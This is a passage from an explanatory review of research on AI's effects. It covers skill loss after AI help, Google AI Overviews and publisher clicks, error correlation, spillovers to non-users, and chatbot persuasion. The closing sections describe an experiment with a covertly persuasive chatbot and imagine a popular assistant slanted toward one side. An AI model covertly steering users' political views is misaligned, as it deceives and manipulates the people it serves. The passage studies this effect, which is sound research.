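
All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment's estimate of the harm is probably too high. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test without being able to do fractions. They also excluded people who failed an attention check. Together, these exclusions removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. As with unequal attrition, the AI group kept weaker participants like those removed from the control group. The later experiments fixed this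 by testing people before they had access to the AI.

In an average of the second and third experiments that gives more weight to the more precise one, skipping rose by about 0.17 SD (95% interval roughly 0.03 to 0.32). So people probably give up more often after losing AI help, but the effect may be small. The evidence that they solve fewer problems is stronger.

Part of the reason may be practice. By the final questions, the control group had worked through all the earlier problems unaided, while many people in the AI group had been copying answers. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers directly. They later solved 65% of the problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated from the start.

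The experiments compared using AI with having no help. They don't test whether AI is worse than a friend reading out the answers or solutions at the back of the book, either of which might have had the same effect. In practice, though, few people have such a friend available all day. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, after a session of about 15 minutes, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows over months of use.

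### Hiding Google's AI summaries

Google now places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a browser extension to hide these summaries from randomly chosen users for two weeks. The extension moved the other results up to fill the gap, and over 95% of users either noticed no change or weren't sure.

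About 42% of searches triggered a summary. In those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.38 outside links when they could see the summary and 0.61 when they couldn't. They clicked on no outside links in 72% of searches with the summary and 54% without it. The fall in clicks is 39.8% in a revised version of the paper, according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%*. In searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved alike, as expected.

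In this case, simply comparing searches with and without summaries would have given almost the right answer. Among users who could see summaries, searches without one led to an average of 0.63 clicks, so the summaries would have appeared to cut clicks by about 40%. Without the summaries, people would evidently click about as often in the searches that trigger them as in other searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) made such a comparison with data from 2025 and found that people clicked on results in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Its caution about cause and effect was reasonable, because nobody could have known without an experiment that confounding would be so small.

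The experiment did not test what people knew. Fewer clicks could mean that the summary answered the question, or that people stopped before reaching an important qualification. Users who lost the summaries searched just as often and said that finding information was just as easy, so the summaries brought no obvious gain in convenience. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) describes a second experiment, by Wang, Gleason and others, which also found fewer visits to publishers and no better user experience. But people are poor judges of how much they have learned. A short quiz the next day on the subjects they had searched for would test this directly.

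There is some evidence that AI summaries in search results affect what people think. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found this effect in an experiment with 2,004 participants. They varied whether a mock results page had a summary, where the summary appeared and whether it emphasised benefits or harms.

In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 37,561 readers on The Washington Post's website in late 2024. Some saw an AI answer above the usual search results, with links to the articles it drew on. Compared with the control group, the AI answers increased the number of searches by 29% and the consumption of information on widely read topics by 69%.

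The second figure counts an answer as consumed once it appears on the screen, even if nobody reads it. If we count only opened articles, 35.1% of readers with AI answers saw something on the widely read topics, compared with 36.9% of readers without them. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the answers were accurate or whether readers remembered them.

### When a 10% error rate is an improvement

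Suppose an AI tool answers 10% of questions wrongly and its users believe whatever they read. Whether it adds to the number of false beliefs depends on what they would otherwise have done with their questions:

| What people would have done with 1,000 questions | False beliefs without the tool | False beliefs with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a source that is wrong 15% of the time | 150 | 100 | −50 |
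| Asked a source that is wrong 5% of the time | 50 | 100 | +50 |
| Not asked anyone | 0 | 100 | +100 |

The same tool can therefore help people who used to rely on rumours and harm people who used to check an encyclopaedia. If a trial finds no average difference between AI and search, gains in the first group could be offsetting losses in the second.

Even a tool that is more accurate than the source it replaces can add false beliefs if it makes people ask much more. If $N$ questions move from a source with error rate $s$ to a tool with error rate $e$, and people also ask $M$ new questions, the change in false beliefs is

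$$e(N+M)-sN$$

If an AI tool is wrong 10% of the time and the sources people used before were wrong 15% of the time, people would end up with more false beliefs only if they asked over 50% more questions than before. With a 29% increase, as at The Washington Post, false beliefs would still fall from 150 to 129 per 1,000 original questions.

People seem to use chatbots both in place of search and alongside it. PPC Land's *Wider ChatGPT search access cuts traditional search 9.4%, study finds* describes a study based on the dates when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to more people. The study's result suggests that some chatbot questions replace searches. But *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who adopt chatbots increasingly combine them with search and visit a wider range of websites.

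The last row of the table makes the tool look worse than it should. The 1,000 new questions also produce 900 true beliefs, which may well outweigh the 100 false ones. People who don't ask a question also often have an opinion anyway. If 30% of them already believed something false, asking the tool would cut the number of false beliefs from 300 to 100.

The comparison also depends on the assumption that users believe everything they read. Suppose people spot a third of the mistakes on websites, because two sites disagree, but none of the mistakes in an AI tool's single fluent answer. Websites that are wrong 15% of the time would then produce as many false beliefs as an AI tool that is wrong 10% of the time. To compare AI with search, researchers therefore have to measure what people believe afterwards as well as how often each source is wrong.

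### The same mistake for everyone

Even when the error rate is the same, the number of people misinformed at once also depends on whether they share a source. Suppose a million people ask whether two common medicines are safe to take together. If each person consults a different source, and each source has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 100,000 people will be misinformed, give or take a few hundred. If everyone reads the same AI answer, with the same 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 90% chance that nobody is misinformed and a 10% chance that all million are.

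The expected number is 100,000 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 300 people in the first and 300,000 in the second. In the first case, someone with the wrong answer will probably meet people who have the right one. In the second, if the answer is wrong, asking a friend who used the same tool won't help. But a company can correct that one answer for everybody at once, which nobody can do for errors spread across thousands of websites.

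Google's summaries reach enough people for this to matter, more than 2 billion according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). But they don't give everyone the same answer. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared results for 14,212 searches and found that AI search results varied more than ordinary ones when researchers repeated a search, changed device or slightly reworded the question. Ordinary websites also copy from one another, so they aren't independent. The real difference between AI and search is therefore smaller than in the example.

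Most trials report only the average number of wrong answers, so they can't show whether people make the same mistakes. To measure this, researchers could have a large group of people use either AI or search, ask them all the same questions, and check how often those who were wrong gave the same wrong answer.

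## How do effects on individuals add up to effects on society?

The simplest way to estimate an AI system's effect on a society is to multiply its average effect on users by the share of people who use it. If a companion chatbot makes each user 0.05 SD lonelier and 40% of a town uses it, the town becomes 0.02 SD lonelier on average. This assumes that users don't affect non-users or each other. If they do, which is called interference, the estimate can be too small or too large, or have the wrong sign.

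### Effects on non-users

Let $Y(1,s)$ be the average outcome for users of an AI system when a share $s$ of the population uses it, and $Y(0,s)$ the average for non-users. An ordinary experiment estimates the difference between the two while everyone else carries on as usual. The effect on the whole population, compared with a world where nobody has the AI, is

$$s\,\{Y(1,s)-Y(0,s)\}+\{Y(0,s)-Y(0,0)\}$$

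The first term is the simple multiplication. The second is the effect of other people's use on someone who doesn't use the AI. An experiment on scattered individuals can't detect this effect because it affects both groups alike.

When a woman talks to a chatbot instead of phoning her mother, her mother misses the call too, but no trial includes her mother. If missed calls like this leave the town's non-users 0.03 SD lonelier than they would otherwise be, the total effect is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 SD, more than twice the 0.02 SD that multiplication gives.

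Adding up individual effects can also overstate the effect on society. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and employers have time for 100 interviews. Half the applicants use AI to write their letters, and 12% of them get an interview, compared with 8% of the rest. The individual effect is 4 percentage points, so multiplying by 500 users gives 20 extra interviews. But there are still only 100 interviews, so other applicants lost any that the AI users gained.

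### Paying for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured how much a decision to quit social media depends on what other people do. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, either alone or together with all participating students at their university. The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers might act on their answers. The researchers promised to arrange the joint exit if they could recruit two thirds of the students at the university.

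| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they want to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment they want to quit when the others are also being asked to | $40 | $36 |
| What they would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Share who are worse off because the platform exists | 64% | 48% |

The first and third rows use different baselines, so they don't contradict each other. If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, a world where everyone uses it is worth −$28 to her. She wants $59 to quit alone, so being the only one without it must be worth about −$87. She therefore stays on TikTok, even though she would pay to have it gone for everyone. When the researchers asked users why, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

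The study is limited because its respondents were all students and, on average, they thought the mass Instagram deactivation had only about a 45% chance of happening. But those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. A general dislike of technology doesn't seem to explain the result, since students asked the same questions about map apps valued them highly. Bursztyn and colleagues kept the main conclusion in the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025.

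In deactivation experiments, people's friends keep using the platform, so the experiments compare using it with being left out of it. If being left out made the people who gave up Facebook in 2020 less happy, a break for everybody would have improved their mood by more than the 0.06 standard deviations that the researchers found. That is a guess, because what people would pay is a different measure from how they feel.

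For AI assistants, the direction of the error probably depends on what people use them for. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes loses nothing when her neighbours do the same, so this use is more like a map app. If a teacher grades essays on a curve and all of a student's classmates use ChatGPT for theirs, the student may be in the same position as the TikTok users.

### Campaigns that cancel out

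In most persuasion experiments, a chatbot argues for one side and nobody argues for the other. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in real contests, rival campaigners often target the same audience. If two equally persuasive chatbots reach the same voters, the net effect could be close to zero, even though either one alone would have moved people by 13 points. Both campaigns would still keep paying for their chatbots, because either would lose voters if it stopped alone.

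People's opinions can change even when the average effect is zero. If each campaign mostly reaches its own supporters and moves them 2 points further from the other side, average opinion stays the same but the gap between the sides grows by 4 points.

Small effects are a bigger concern when they go in the same direction. Suppose chatbots lead 1% of 10 million voters to switch sides. If each switch is equally likely to go in either direction, the 100,000 switches will typically give one side a net gain of only about 300 votes. If they all go the same way, the gain is 100,000. A slight slant in one very popular assistant could therefore matter more than a dozen competing campaigns whose chatbots are far more persuasive but push voters in different directions.

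### Replacing people and costing less than people

If a campaign uses AI for conversations that its volunteers would otherwise have had, the AI adds only the difference between its effect and theirs. In Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments, that difference was 5.6 points per conversation. If the voter would otherwise have talked to nobody, the AI would add 12.9 points.

An AI that is no better than a person at a harmful task can still do far more harm if it is cheap enough to be used much more often. Suppose a fraudster's chatbot and a human accomplice each deceive 1% of the people they contact. An experiment comparing their success rates would find no difference. But if the accomplice can contact 20 people a day and the chatbot 2,000, the number of victims rises from one every five days to 20 a day. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a shortage of human workers used to limit scams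 and influence campaigns.

Cheap labour makes less difference when the main cost is getting people's attention. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a political chatbot and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents for the AI, so a free chatbot would have saved just over 1%.

Chen and colleagues' estimate that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than advertisements also depends heavily on how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would persist in real life. They asked 12 experts to estimate this. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, which gives a cost of $100 per persuaded voter. The median would give about $7, far below their estimate of $48 to $74 for chatbots, which assumes that a chatbot loses none of its effect outside the experiment.

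### Randomising schools and towns

To measure effects on non-users, researchers can randomly assign whole groups instead of individuals. For example, a randomly chosen half of a set of schools could block AI companions for a year. Surveying every student at all the schools, including those who never used a companion, would measure both terms of the formula above.

This takes many more people, because students at the same school share teachers and a neighbourhood and tend to resemble one another. Surveying 500 of them provides less information than surveying 500 students from 500 schools. If $m$ is the number of students surveyed per school and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in loneliness that lies between schools, the required sample grows by a factor of

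$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 500 students per school and $\rho=0.02$, the factor is about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would take roughly 17,000 students (about 35 schools) in each half of the experiment, instead of 1,600 students. Surveying more students per school hardly helps, because even with unlimited students in each school, the researchers would need more than 30 schools in each half.

A more informative design also varies the share of people who get access. Researchers could randomly assign schools to give an AI tutor to none, a quarter or three quarters of their students, and then randomly choose which students get it. Comparing students with and without the tutor at the same school gives the individual effect. Comparing students without it across schools shows how other students' use affects them. This could also reveal a threshold, for example if study groups survive when a few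 members have a tutor but collapse when most do. But splitting the schools among several levels leaves fewer at each, so the study needs more schools.

Effects also spread beyond the group, because students have friends at other schools. Towns are more self-contained, but there are fewer of them and each costs more to include. For a national election, researchers can compare the country with a second version of itself only in a simulation. The closest real examples are staggered launches, such as Facebook's arrival at one college after another.

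### When some of the accounts are AI agents

Some accounts on online platforms now belong to AI agents, and nobody knows exactly which. A change to a platform that helps people may affect the agents differently, so an experiment that averages over all accounts mixes the two effects.

Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, propose a way to estimate the effect on people alone. It requires a probability that each account is human, for instance from a bot detector, but no list of which accounts interact. The researchers sort accounts into groups that differ in their expected share of humans and in how often they received the treatment. They then fit one equation to the groups' average outcomes over time. For a group with human share $q$ and treated share $\pi$, the average outcome is, in simplified form,

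$$q\,(\delta_H+\pi\,\tau_H)+(1-q)\,(\delta_A+\pi\,\tau_A)+\text{spillovers}$$

Here $\delta_H$ and $\delta_A$ are the starting levels for humans and AI agents, and $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ are the direct effects of the treatment on each. The spillovers depend on how many accounts in the whole population are treated and on how active everyone was in the previous round. The researchers set $q$ to 1 and use the equation to predict what humans would do if every account were treated and if none were.

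Comparing groups with different shares of humans makes it possible to estimate the effect in an entirely human group. If the treatment changes the average outcome by +0.32 in a group that is 80% human and by −0.23 in one that is 20% human, the effect rises by about 0.09 for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of humans. At that rate, the effect in an entirely human group would be about +0.50.

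Overman and colleagues tested the new method on a simulated dating forum with 100 humans and 100 bots, all played by the same language model. The treatment replaced one of the four threads in a user's feed with a story about a happy couple. Each user's activity score was the number of threads they liked or replied to, from 0 to 4. The treatment raised the humans' score by 0.505 and lowered the bots' by 0.418, so the average effect across all users was +0.043. All five standard methods gave estimates near zero. With a fairly good bot detector, the new method's estimate for humans was off by an average of 0.037.

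The simulation favoured the method. The researchers told the humans to be optimistic and the bots to be cynical, which built in the opposite reactions that make standard methods fail. They also gave the method the correct overall share of humans, which a real platform would have to estimate. The equation uses the same spillover term for every group, so its estimates could be wrong if people and bots respond differently to what other accounts do. A more accurate bot detector also did not always reduce the error. In the last round, the most accurate of the three detectors gave the largest error, −0.159, perhaps because the method needs groups with different shares of humans.

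### How far could AI persuasion move a population?

The persuasion experiments provide enough numbers for a rough calculation. In the eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, one open conversation moved people by 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, while a covertly persuasive chatbot moved its users by 1 point. If there are no effects on non-users and no rival campaign, the shift in the whole population is

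$$\text{effect per person}\times\text{share reached}\times\text{share of the effect that remains}$$

We assume that 1% of people agree to the open conversation, close to the 0.9% who did after seeing Chen and colleagues' paid advertisement, and that 15% of its effect remains after several months, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. We assume that half the population uses the covert chatbot. Its 1-point effect is already an average over all its users, including those who never mentioned the policy.

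| Assumptions | Shift in the population, in points |
|---|---|
| Open: 1% reached, 15% remains | 0.03 |
| Open: 1% reached, no fading (the night before an election) | 0.21 |
| Open: 10% reached, 15% remains | 0.32 |
| Covert: 50% reached, no fading | 0.50 |
| Covert: 50% reached, 15% remains | 0.08 |
| Covert: 10% reached, no fading | 0.10 |

With the starting assumptions, the covert chatbot has 16 times the total effect of the open conversations (0.50 against 0.03), although it is 21 times less persuasive per person. This fits the argument of *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. But much of the difference arises because the calculation lets only the open conversations' effect fade. If both effects fade to 15% of their original size, the ratio is about 2.4. The right ratio depends on whether the chatbot keeps trying to persuade people, because while they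 go on using it, new conversations can replace the effect that has worn off. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers studying partisan media have generally assumed both that the effect of one exposure fades and that repeated exposures add up.

The experiment's covert chatbot also argued against whatever each user already believed. If a real assistant did that, it would push the two sides towards each other and might hardly change the average. Someone who wanted to shift a whole country's opinion would have the assistant argue for the same side with everyone. If half the users were already on that side, only the other half could switch, and the average shift would be nearer 0.25 points than 0.50.

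The 1-point estimate is very uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size, comparing only their final yes-or-no answers would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The true effect could then be anywhere from −3 to +5 points, and the population shift from −1.5 to +2.5. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that range, but probably not enough to exclude zero. The experiment's other measure, an attitude scale, suggests a larger effect. On that scale, the covert chatbot had about a tenth of the open conversation's effect, and a tenth of 21 points is about 2.

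For open persuasion, the most important unknown is how many people will agree to a conversation. Raising that share from 1% to 10% multiplies the result by ten. For AI persuasion as a whole, the size of the covert effect matters more, because the uncertainty about it is larger than any of the totals in the table. That uncertainty is also hard to reduce, because reliably detecting a 1-point effect on a yes-or-no question would take about 39,000 people in each group, or perhaps half that after adjusting for their earlier views. A company with a popular assistant could recruit that many people far more easily than a university could.
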